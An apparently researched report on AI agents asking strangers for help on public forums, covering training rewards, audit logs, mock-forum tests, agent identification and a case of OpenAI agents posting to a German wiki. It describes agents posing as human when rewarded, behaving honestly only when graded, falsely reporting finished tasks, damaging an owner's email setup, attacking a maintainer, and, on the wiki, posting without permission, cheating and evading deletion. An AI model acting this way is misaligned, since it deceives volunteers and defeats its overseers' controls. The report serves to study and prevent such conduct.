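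Developers can also change how a model learns. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, since machine-written text contains many of them. Models trained this way still began to collapse, but only with more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

A more direct remedy is to check synthetic text before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this in linear regression, a simple statistical model that fits a straight line to data. Filtering can make the next model better than the last, but the result depends on how strict the checker is and whether it is biased.

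Suppose a biased checker rejects every sample from a normal distribution that is more than two standard deviations from the mean, because such values look wrong. It rejects fewer than 5 per cent of the samples but removes about 23 per cent of the variance in one round, whereas chance alone removes 1 per cent when n = 100. A moderator who deletes answers because they look odd may similarly reduce the variety of answers on a forum.

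### What votes, tests and labels can catch

Forums have ways of checking answers before they become training data. The oldest is voting, which works best when many readers have the same problem and can try the answer. It works less well for something like a strange fault in a new chip, because few readers can test the answer on the same problem.

A popular answer may not be the best one. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), people chose between two answers to each question without knowing which one Stack Overflow had marked as best. They agreed with the site 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The site was not necessarily wrong in the other cases, because the judges saw only the text and may have known less than the person who asked. Style can also sway readers. Liu cites Kabir and colleagues' finding that people preferred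 ChatGPT's answers about a third of the time, usually because of how they were written.

Corrections often appear only in the comments. *RAG-Reflect* (2026) cites studies of Stack Overflow in which commenters pointed out outdated or faulty answers but nobody changed the answers. A company that collects answers without their comments would miss those warnings. An agent that finds a mistake should therefore ask for a change to the answer, or post a correction where the forum's rules allow it.

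A well-written wrong answer is more likely to persuade a reader than to pass a test. If a reply includes code, an agent can run it and report the software version, the command and the result. This would reveal the imaginary setting immediately. But a fix can pass a test for the wrong reason, for example by switching off the part of the program that shows the error. An agent should check that the rest of the program still works, and ideally that the fault returns when it removes the fix. Tests don't help with questions about experience, such as when people can manage stairs after a knee operation.

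A provenance label records where a text came from, such as a person, a named model or an automated test. It would let an AI company leave out unchecked chatbot answers, or keep the real logs in an agent's post and discard its theories. It doesn't show whether the text is true, since people make mistakes and models are often right. It also relies on posters to label their text honestly, so companies can't safely assume that a person wrote every unlabelled page.

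These checks are most useful together. A reader learns far more from "A model suggested this fix, and it worked on version 5.4 in the attached log" than from a vote count or an AI label. An agent can easily write that sentence, as long as its operator keeps it running long enough to try the answer.

### Why agents on Moltbook sound alike

Agents can also become repetitive by talking to one another. Lai and colleagues studied 13.5 million posts and comments from Moltbook, the social network for agents, between January and June 2026. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between texts. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and unrelated posts by different Reddit users have a distance of about 0.89.

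In a typical week, a Moltbook agent's posts were more alike than a Reddit user's, with an average distance between posts of 0.49 compared with 0.79. Agents also resembled their neighbours more than people resembled theirs. Over an agent's first four weeks, the average distance between its posts fell by about 0.013 a week, while Reddit users showed no such decline.

About one agent in eight was an exception, ranking in the top fifth both for variety in its own posts and for difference from other agents. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of the more varied agents tended to value originality and to supply a wide range of material. One said he had given his agent "a library card". These owners chose to take part, and their agents may have differed for other reasons, so the study doesn't prove that a wider range of material would make an agent more original.

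It is also only indirect evidence about technical forums. Lai and colleagues did not train a model on the posts, and most conversation on Moltbook isn't about fixing a particular fault. Similar answers do no harm when a question has one right answer, such as the command for undoing a change. They are a problem when a fault has an unusual cause and every agent suggests the usual one. A forum where agents answer only one another might then repeat the same failed fixes.

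### Test questions that become training data

Public answers can also spoil benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. If an agent can post online during a benchmark, it may ask a forum about a question it can't solve, and its score then partly measures what the forum's volunteers know. The question and answer also stay online, where a later model may learn them during training and repeat the answer without being able to work it out.

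Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model answers 120 correctly, or 60 per cent. Its agents post 20 of the questions it missed, and people answer them. If the next model is no more capable but has memorised those 20 answers, it will score 70 per cent, and anyone who compares the two scores will wrongly conclude that the newer model is more capable.

Newer questions offer some protection against leaked answers. Chen included mathematics exams from 2024 and 2025 that came out after the older models' training data ended. This works only until companies train new models on pages that discuss those exams. Nie and colleagues used unsolved questions, which have no answers to leak, but each question stops being useful for testing later models once somebody publishes a solution.

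Some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that AI companies can find the questions and exclude them from training. An agent that copies one question into a forum post will probably leave the string out, and if it rewords the question, a search for the original text may miss the post too.

The people who run a test can do the most to prevent this. They can switch off the agent's posting tools, or let it send questions only to a private group that has agreed to keep them secret. If a question leaks anyway, the benchmark's maintainers can drop it and recalculate the older models' scores without it. Deleting the thread is worth doing, but it won't remove copies that companies have already collected.

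## Training agents to ask well

A developer can prevent some careless or misleading posts by training agents to ask well. A well-trained agent would notice when it lacks a fact it needs and try easier ways to find it before asking anyone. It would post rarely, say that it is an AI, write questions that strangers can answer quickly, and report back what worked.

Recent experiments have trained models to notice missing facts, check other sources, and ask fewer, better questions. In most, the agent asks a simulated user who wants the task done. None rewarded an agent for telling strangers that it is an AI, or for going back to tell them whether their fix worked.

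### Noticing what is missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice when they need help. They took 300 programming and database tasks that strong models could usually solve, and removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how many seconds count as quick. The agent could question a second model, which played a colleague and supplied a fact only when the agent asked for it directly.

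Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts from the start, and 39 per cent when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 per cent, and its questions covered only 23 per cent of the missing facts.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. But calibration helps only if the agent acts on its doubts. KnowNo, a robot-planning system from 2023, asked a person for help when more than one next step seemed plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 often failed to act on its doubts, and in 45 per cent of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

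Newer models do much better on the same test, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On its leaderboard in December 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, and Meta's Muse Wonder had the top score of 79.7. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some newer models may have trained on them, but a rise this large probably reflects some real improvement.

An agent also has to ask in time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents a missing fact at different points in a task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the true goal a tenth of the way through succeeded in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for agents that learned it halfway through and 40 per cent for agents that never learned it. A late answer could even do harm: agents that had nearly finished when they learned which data to use succeeded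 in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for those that never found out. These figures come from small samples and superseded models.

Since a forum may take hours to reply, an agent that posts a question should not build on a guess while it waits.

### Putting a price on questions

Several teams have trained agents to ask questions through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Trinh and colleagues gave a fairly small model 0.3 points for each question that uncovered a missing fact and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each attempt, the model received up to 1 more point, depending on the share of missing facts it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on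 programming tasks, and vice versa.

Those numbers suit agents that ask too little. Even without the final bonus, a question raises the agent's expected reward if it has more than a one-in-four chance of being useful. An agent that accepted the same odds on a forum might waste strangers' time with up to three in four of its questions. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) used a larger penalty of 0.5 points when a model asked for information it didn't need. It also added 0.5 points for asking when a fact was missing, even if the model's final answer was wrong.

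Penalising questions too heavily can make never asking the best policy. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, scores a robot by dividing its share of correct actions by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90 per cent of the time and asks at every other step scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. A robot that never asks and is right only 65 per cent of the time scores higher, at 0.65. Such a penalty may be reasonable for a robot that lays the table, but not for one that hands out medicine.

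One solution is to vary the penalty for asking. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a model the penalty for each question in advance and subtracted it from the final score. The model answered ambiguous queries, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. After training, it asked for clarification 55 per cent of the time with no penalty, 43 per cent with a penalty of 2 points out of 100 per question, and 18 per cent with a penalty of 20. It also adjusted to penalties it had not seen in training. An operator could give such an agent a low penalty for questions to the operator and a much higher one for public posts.

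Penalizing an agent for asking questions needn't make it less successful. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents vague descriptions of software faults and trained them to find the code that needed changing. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full description. An agent lost 0.1 points for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would require the user to do research.

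Sun and colleagues trained one agent only to succeed and another to also take the user's effort and preferences into account. The agents scored 56.8 and 56.3 for accuracy, respectively, but the second demanded little of the user in 76 per cent of sessions, compared with 42 per cent for the first. When the researchers removed only the penalty for user effort, the agent asked more and more questions that demanded a lot of the user as training went on.

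Capping the number of questions is cruder but dependable. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited eight models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. Its measure of the user's burden adds 1 point for each question, up to 1 more if the question is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it was unnecessary. A cap of three questions cut the burden by 36 per cent, and a cap of one by 73 per cent.

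The agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of their task scores under the caps, but this overstates how well the caps worked, because the agents would have earned much of that score without asking anything. A cap of one question preserved only about half of the gain from asking.

Asking more questions didn't necessarily help an agent more. On telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues also had people compare conversations with the same number of questions. The judges usually found the conversation with more avoidable questions more tiring, while question length made little difference.

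Some methods directly target avoidable questions. *CONTRA* (2026) writes a program for each possible answer to a question, runs the programs, and keeps the question only if their behavior differs. *IntentRL* (2026) deducts points for questions that repeat earlier ones, stray off topic, or only restate the request.

Training an agent to ask better questions can also help it find facts without asking people. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a model worked as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. After training, it asked slightly fewer questions, found more of what it needed in the shop's records, and completed about a third of its tasks, up from an eighth. The test had only 25 tasks.

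### A willing user and a forum of strangers

These results apply only partly to forums. The user in such an experiment benefits if the task succeeds, usually has the missing fact, can be expected to reply, and doesn't need to be told that the asker is an AI. Little of this is true on a forum, which may not allow agents at all. An agent could therefore score well in these experiments without learning anything about permission or disclosure.

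Some of the rewards would discourage good public questions. Sun and colleagues give the largest penalty to questions that would make the user consult documentation or debug code. That makes sense when the user gave the agent that work to do, but forums exist largely to answer hard questions. A hard question may be the best kind to post, provided the agent has done the easy work first.

A reward for public questions would also have to count readers separately from answerers. Wang and colleagues' model of searching and asking applies one penalty when a question is submitted and another when it is answered. On a forum, the first penalty would apply once for every reader.

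An experiment in the video game Minecraft comes closer to asking an outside expert. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) trained an agent to consult a person who knew things missing from the model's training data. The agent's success rate rose by 32 per cent on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70 per cent on very hard ones. This supports the idea that people can supply knowledge that a model lacks, but the expert's role in the experiment was to help.

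### What a reward for answers teaches

An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks may learn never to ask, because a lucky guess scores as well as a careful question. An agent may instead learn to ask all the time if questions often help and are never penalized. On a forum, it may also learn to lie about being an AI.

Suppose a post that discloses it comes from an AI gets an answer 30 per cent of the time, and the same question gets one 50 per cent of the time if the agent poses as human. These figures are invented. The agent earns 1 point for an answer, so it averages 0.3 points for an honest post and 0.5 for a dishonest one. If someone detects the lie with probability d, and the agent then loses F points, posing as human earns on average

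0.5 − d × F

Honesty earns a higher reward on average only if d × F is more than 0.2, where d is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. If the chance of detection is one in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points, four times the value of an answer. The developer may have created this incentive unintentionally, since answers seem a sensible sign of a good question.

Deducting points for volunteers' time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the deduction is 0.4 points per post. It lowers the average reward for both kinds of post by the same amount, to −0.1 for an honest post and 0.1 for a dishonest one, so the agent gives up its honest posts and keeps the dishonest ones. The table also shows the effect of an expected penalty (d × F) of 0.25.

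| What the reward counts | Honest post | Posing as human | No post | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | Pose as human |
| Answers and external cost | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Pose as human |
| Answers and penalty | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | Post honestly |
| Answers, external cost and penalty | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0 | Don't post |

The last result is right, because this question burdens volunteers more than its answer is worth. If the burden on volunteers were only 0.1, the same reward would favour an honest post, which would score 0.20 points, compared with 0.15 for a dishonest one.

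In practice, a dishonest post may burden volunteers more, since more of them answer it. If the burden falls entirely on those who answer, and each answer's burden is half of its value to the agent, the advantage of posing shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. The advantage disappears only when the burden equals the value, and then there is no reason to ask. The reward therefore needs a separate term for honesty.

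Training models to win people's approval can make them dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine cases out of ten, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent, but in the other model's posts it fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 per cent. The models were competing for attention, not asking for help, so this is indirect evidence about agents that ask questions in public.

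### Written principles

The easiest way to shape an agent's behaviour is to write down what it should do. A principle such as "never let a stranger think you are human" can cover situations that the training examples don't. But a model that can state the principle may still apply it badly.

When Zhang and colleagues told agents to ask sparingly, the burden on users fell by only 16 per cent, much less than with a cap. Models can also respond to a stated penalty in the wrong way. Berant and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash how many points it would lose for each question, without training it further. As the penalty rose from 0 to 20 points, the share of cases in which the model asked a question rose from 24 to 50 per cent. For the newer Gemini 3 Flash, that share fell from 34 to 22 per cent.

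Qu and colleagues' tests of overeager agents suggest that exact limits may work better than telling agents to use their judgement. For example, "Post at most one question, and only after the operator approves it" leaves less to interpret than "ask sparingly".

### Demonstrations

A developer can also train a model to imitate good questions. Stack Overflow's archive is an obvious source, but it contains only the questions that people posted, not the ones they dropped because they found the answer first. *AgentAsk* (2025), which trains agents to question one another, similarly argues that imitating recorded cases can't teach a model when not to ask. Its method therefore adds reinforcement learning, with a penalty when a question fails to settle the matter.

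The people who wrote the archive's questions also mention their own laptops, bosses and deadlines. A model that imitates these questions closely may learn to present itself as a person, even if it is never rewarded for lying.

Developers could write demonstrations to fill these gaps. In one, an agent might find the answer in an old thread and delete its draft question. In another, it might return to a thread to report that a suggested fix had failed. Such examples take time to write, and they can't cover every forum's customs.

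An agent can also learn from the answers it gets. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), whenever an agent seeks outside help, the system saves the problem with the expert's reasoning and answer, and later trains the agent on all three. This could reduce repeat questions, but on a forum it would mean training a model on volunteers' work.

### Simulated forums

In a simulated forum, other models would play the volunteers. The developer would give the agent a problem that it can't solve without a fact that only one or two volunteers know. Some of the others would offer wrong guesses, and most would never reply. A simulated moderator would close duplicate questions and enforce rules that differ from one forum to the next.

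The reward would give credit for finishing the task, subtract the time spent by every simulated reader and answerer, and penalise false claims about who is asking. It could also include a small bonus when the agent reports which fix worked, if the report matches the agent's logs. The agent could practise thousands of times without using any volunteer's time.

The main weakness is that the agent adapts to simulated people who may not resemble real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) divides the problem in two: simulated users may behave differently from people, and automatic scores may differ from people's judgements of an exchange.

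Sun and colleagues found signs of both when 33 programmers tried their trained agent. It asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, against 35 per cent for the comparison models, and the programmers thought the number of questions was about right in 79 per cent of cases. But some complained of excessive or generic questions. Questions that took real effort to answer had been rare in the simulation, but with the programmers the agent asked more of them than the other models did.

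Small changes in how simulated users behave can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that checks each question against a record of the user's earlier answers before sending it. With GPT-6 Astra and a cap of one question, the method raised the task score by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions.

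Patient volunteers might not be enough to fix an agent that asks too few questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained one version of a model with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones. Both versions became much better at filling in details missing from a request. But both tended to ask fewer questions when they chose the number than when the test set it.

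The effect of an AI label would be especially hard to simulate. Unless someone has measured how much a label reduces answers on a real forum, the developer would have to guess, and the agent would learn from that guess. If the simulated volunteers avoid labelled posts more than real ones do, training will exaggerate the benefit of posing as human.

Bad habits that an agent learns in a simulation may also work on people. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original model and one from the trained model, and people preferred the trained model's pitch 56 per cent of the time. The training had also slightly increased the share of pitches that misrepresented the product.

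### Feedback from real moderators

Moderators know things that a simulation may miss, such as which polite, tidy questions would still annoy a forum's regulars. But reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than they could reasonably give. Sun and colleagues' training ran for 200 rounds with a batch size of 64, or at least 12,800 practice sessions. If a moderator spent one minute on each, that would take more than 210 hours of the volunteer time that the training is meant to save.

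An easy way to train the agent is to deduct points whenever moderators remove one of its posts. But a forum's ban on AI mostly catches agents that admit to being AI, so the agent could raise its score by hiding that it is an AI instead of staying off the forum, as it should.

A safer arrangement is to pay a few moderators to rate private drafts that they know come from an agent. They could judge whether the forum would allow the question, whether anyone could answer it, and whether the label is clear. The developer could then use a few hundred ratings to correct the simulated moderator, which would do most of the scoring. But moderators disagree with one another, and one forum's preferences may not suit another.

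### Behaving well only for the grader

An agent trained on any of these rewards may learn to satisfy the grader instead of to ask well. It would then label its posts as AI-written when it expects them to be checked and pose as human when it doesn't. If every practice post is checked, its training record would look the same as an honest agent's.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell such models apart. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured this by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changed.

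The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty; for others, these preferences were reversed. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test.

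All the copies then faced coding tasks in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the work. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

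These results show that a model can behave honestly because it expects honesty to score well, and stop when that expectation changes. They don't predict how often a released agent would pose as human, because the versions tested lacked safety training, the trend appeared on only some tasks, and none of the tasks involved asking strangers for help.

More training of the same kind may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader's preference already gets a high score, so training cannot penalise this strategy. Training a different model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

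Developers should therefore not rely on training alone to ensure disclosure or limit the number of posts. Software can label posts and cap their number whatever the agent believes about its grader. Training is more useful for judgements that software can't easily make, such as whether a question is worth a stranger's time, and developers should test those judgements in settings that give the agent no sign that it is being graded.

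## Auditing what agents post

Software can label an agent's posts and limit their number, but somebody has to check that it does. A labeled question within the limit can still be poor. A volunteer who reads one polite question can't see that the same operator posted forty others that day, so an auditor needs records of all the operator's questions.

### What the log should contain

An auditor has to trace each post to whoever is responsible for it, so the log should link the post to an agent, a run, an operator and an approval. The first entry gives the agent's model version and instructions. The run is the attempt at a task during which the agent posted, including its earlier searches and tests. The operator can appear under a lasting pseudonym if somebody can reach them. The approval records who approved the post, when, and the exact text they read, since an agent could change its draft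 afterwards. An auditor looking into the issue Codex filed overnight would start with the approval, because it would be blank.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reports of harm involving agents rely largely on public data, which leave out an agent's written reasoning and browser history. If an agent asks a question that an old thread already answers, an auditor without a record of the run can't tell whether the agent skipped the search or found the thread and misread it.

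Separate software, rather than the agent, should write this log, recording each post as it leaves the agent's machine. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) studied agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and virtual machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. The agents could also edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

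The operator could also tamper with the log. To help detect this, the software can store in each entry a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from its contents. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The operator could recompute all the later hashes too, so the software should send the latest hash to the auditor every day. This hash doesn't reveal what the log contains, but it lets the auditor check later whether anyone has rewritten the log.

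A log can also be incomplete, for example if an agent posts by a route that the software doesn't record. Suppose the log lists 200 posts. The auditor searches the web independently and finds 50 of the operator's posts, 40 of which are in the log. This suggests that the log contains about 80 per cent of the posts and that there are about 250 in total. The true total is probably higher, because posts missing from the log are more likely to lack a label and so are harder to find.

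The log itself creates a privacy risk because it holds the code and names that the agent left out of its posts. An operator can reduce this risk by deleting full records after a few months and showing the auditor only the runs selected for inspection.

### Five measures and an example

Suppose an operator's agents worked on 40 tasks in a month and posted eight questions. This invented log shows what happened to them.

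| Post | Task | Approved | Labelled as AI | Duplicate | Removed | Problem solved | Fix posted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 15 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 22 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | – |
| 5 | 22 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | – |
| 6 | 31 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | 31 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
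| 8 | 38 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | – |

An auditor can calculate five measures from it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | Posts ÷ tasks | 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2 |
| Share disclosed | Labelled posts ÷ posts | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Share duplicated | Posts repeating an answered question ÷ posts | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |
| Share removed | Posts that moderators removed ÷ posts | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |
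| Share posted back | Posts followed by a report of the fix ÷ posts whose problem the agent solved | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |

The rows are more informative than the totals. They show that both unlabelled posts came from task 31 and that nobody approved either, so the auditor should find out how that run got past the approval gate.

The share of posts removed is misleading by itself. Moderators removed two of the six labelled posts and neither of the two unlabelled ones, perhaps because they didn't recognise the unlabelled posts as an agent's work. As in training, counting removals rewards hiding that an AI wrote the post, so the auditor should calculate the share separately for labelled and unlabelled posts.

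Operators can manipulate other measures too. For example, they can halve the number of questions per task by splitting each task in two, even though their agents still post just as many questions. The auditor should therefore also count posts per month on each forum. A low count may mean that an agent is guessing when it should ask someone.

An auditor can't read every post by a large operator, so the auditor needs a random sample big enough to catch unlabelled posts. If a share r of all posts lack a label, the chance that a sample of n posts contains none of them is about (1 − r)ⁿ. When one post in a hundred lacks a label, that chance is 37 per cent for a sample of 100 and 5 per cent for a sample of 300. Posts without an approval are the most likely to break rules, so the auditor should read all of those and sample the rest.

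### Tests in a mock forum

Developers who rely on logs find bad conduct only after volunteers have dealt with it. They can find some of it earlier by testing the agent on a mock forum, a private site with old threads, written rules, and members played by models or paid people. Like the simulated forums used for training, a mock forum takes up no volunteer time. But developers should keep the test scenarios out of training, or the agent may learn only to pass the tests.

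The most useful scenarios make good conduct expensive.

| Situation | What the agent should do | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The rules forbid posts from agents, and only a member knows the answer | Tell the operator that it is stuck | Posting anyway |
| Members ignore labelled questions but answer people | Keep the label and accept the silence | Posing as human |
| A member asks whether the asker is a bot | Say that it is, and who runs it | Denying it or changing the subject |
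| A moderator removes the question | Stop, and tell the operator | Reposting under another name |
| An old thread contains the answer | Use the answer without posting | Asking again |

Each test works best as a pair of runs that differ in one respect. Suppose an agent labels 98 of 100 posts on a forum that answers everyone, but only 80 of 100 on a forum where labelled posts get no replies. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the result shows that the agent sometimes drops the label when labelled posts go unanswered. The combined rate of 89 per cent would not reveal this. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in a similar way, by changing only what a model believed about its grader.

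An agent that recognises the mock forum as a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this test awareness among the limits of testing a finished model shortly before release. Using real threads, with their typing errors and slow replies, would make the forum harder to recognise as a test. Testers can also compare runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't.

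Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also warns that serious risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A developer should therefore run the mock-forum tests before giving any agent access to the live web, even one it uses only for research.

### How agents have treated third parties

Existing audits mostly studied agents doing other jobs, so they are indirect evidence about agents that ask strangers for help. Shapira and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a mock forum. It used private servers on Discord, a chat service. The agents ran on OpenClaw, and each had an owner, the equivalent of an operator. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

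Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and shared libellous claims with one another. Some failures happened without an attacker. One agent, whose owner had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. On a forum, the same fault could fill a thread with repeated follow-ups.

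In another case, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a fictional password secret from its owner, then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher twice approved a more drastic step, it reset its email setup and lost access to its mail. Ash had damaged its owner's system to comply with a request from someone with no authority over it, so a mock forum should also include members who make unreasonable requests.

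Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures happen. They also gave the agents unrestricted command-line access and, against OpenClaw's advice, let untrusted people message them. The agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone. This made them tiresome to set up, but when an agent is stuck, asking its owner is safer than posting without permission.

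After Scott Shambaugh closed an agent's proposal for Matplotlib, the agent's account responded with a blog post attacking him. A mock forum should therefore include a maintainer who refuses to help, and testers should watch what the agent does next. Testers could also check whether the agent uses only its own account, because some agents in Lim and Neo's audit used a colleague's login.

### Identifying an agent from outside

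Moderators can't see an operator's log, so they need another way to tell which posts come from agents and who runs those agents. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a priority of its agent standards initiative, announced in February 2026. A detector like the one behind the EA Forum's labels analyzes only the wording of a post. Four other methods are meant to identify the account, the traffic, the agent or the person.

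An operator can register an agent's account by telling the forum that it belongs to an agent, as Reddit asks developers to do. The forum then has a record linking the operator to everything the agent asks, and those questions could reveal a company's plans or a person's illness. Registration fails when an agent uses its operator's personal account, as Codex did.

To sign an agent's traffic, the company that hosts the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the secret key to sign each request the agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. However, websites that compare their records can follow a key from site to site. If all of a company's agents share one key, websites learn less about each operator, but a moderator also can't tell which operator to contact.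 An agent on someone's home computer may not sign its requests, so a missing signature doesn't prove that the visitor is human.

An agent identifier is a lasting code for one agent, which a registry can match to its operator. A moderator could use it to block the agent or find its other posts. A competitor could also use it to find those posts, and Gurung and colleagues showed how much a series of harmless-looking searches can reveal. The registry could limit this by giving the agent a different code on each site and linking the codes only after a complaint. Identifiers do little good if an operator can get unlimited new ones, or if nobody at the registry deals with complaints.

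Proof of personhood instead requires people to show that they are human. It reduces privacy for every member, including those who have never used an agent, because some versions require biometric data. It also has the same gap as Reddit's checks, since a person can pass the check on an agent's behalf.

The best combination for public questions is probably a signature from the hosting company and a separate identifier for each site. A forum could then limit each operator's posts without learning anyone's name. But these methods identify only agents whose operators cooperate, so a forum still has to decide how to treat accounts that provide neither.

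### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, agents took over much of DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. Outsiders had little more than the agents' self-chosen names to identify them by. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, and her colleagues found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) counted about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

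The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually a series of five questions. They had permission to read the web but not to write on it, yet they found a way to post. Their first posts on DseWiki, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. From 16 June they messaged one another directly, asked for answers and pooled their results, which let them use others' work to cheat on their tasks.

The wiki's administrator thought the pages were spam and began deleting them in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent noticed the order and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that the administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Some agents also impersonated the site's moderators.

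There is no sign that the agents asked the wiki's human users for anything, so we can learn little from the case about how agents treat people who answer them. It is much better evidence that agents may post without permission and keep posting after someone removes their work. It also suggests two more scenarios for a mock forum. In one, the agent is allowed to read the site but not to post. In the other, it finds that another agent has left answers to its test, and it should report this to its developer.

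These agents weren't meant to post at all, so a log that covered only an approved posting tool would have contained none of this. The company's software would have had to monitor everything the agents sent to the web.

The evidence connecting the posts to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half of the accounts had names that suggested the company, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names in six weeks, so blocking them by name would not have worked. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a few in early July.

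### What OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI at first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company then confirmed the incident and called it a case of misalignment similar to others it had disclosed. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary set of rules for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports of concerning conduct.

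OpenAI did not say in its confirmation what it had known about the wiki or when it had learned of it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Von Arx and colleagues could read what the agents wrote on the wiki, but not the reasoning behind it, which only OpenAI has. They could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They inferred from the visits and the sudden silence that OpenAI had stepped in. They rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the edit history but could not recover some short posts, because the sites save only edits above a certain length.

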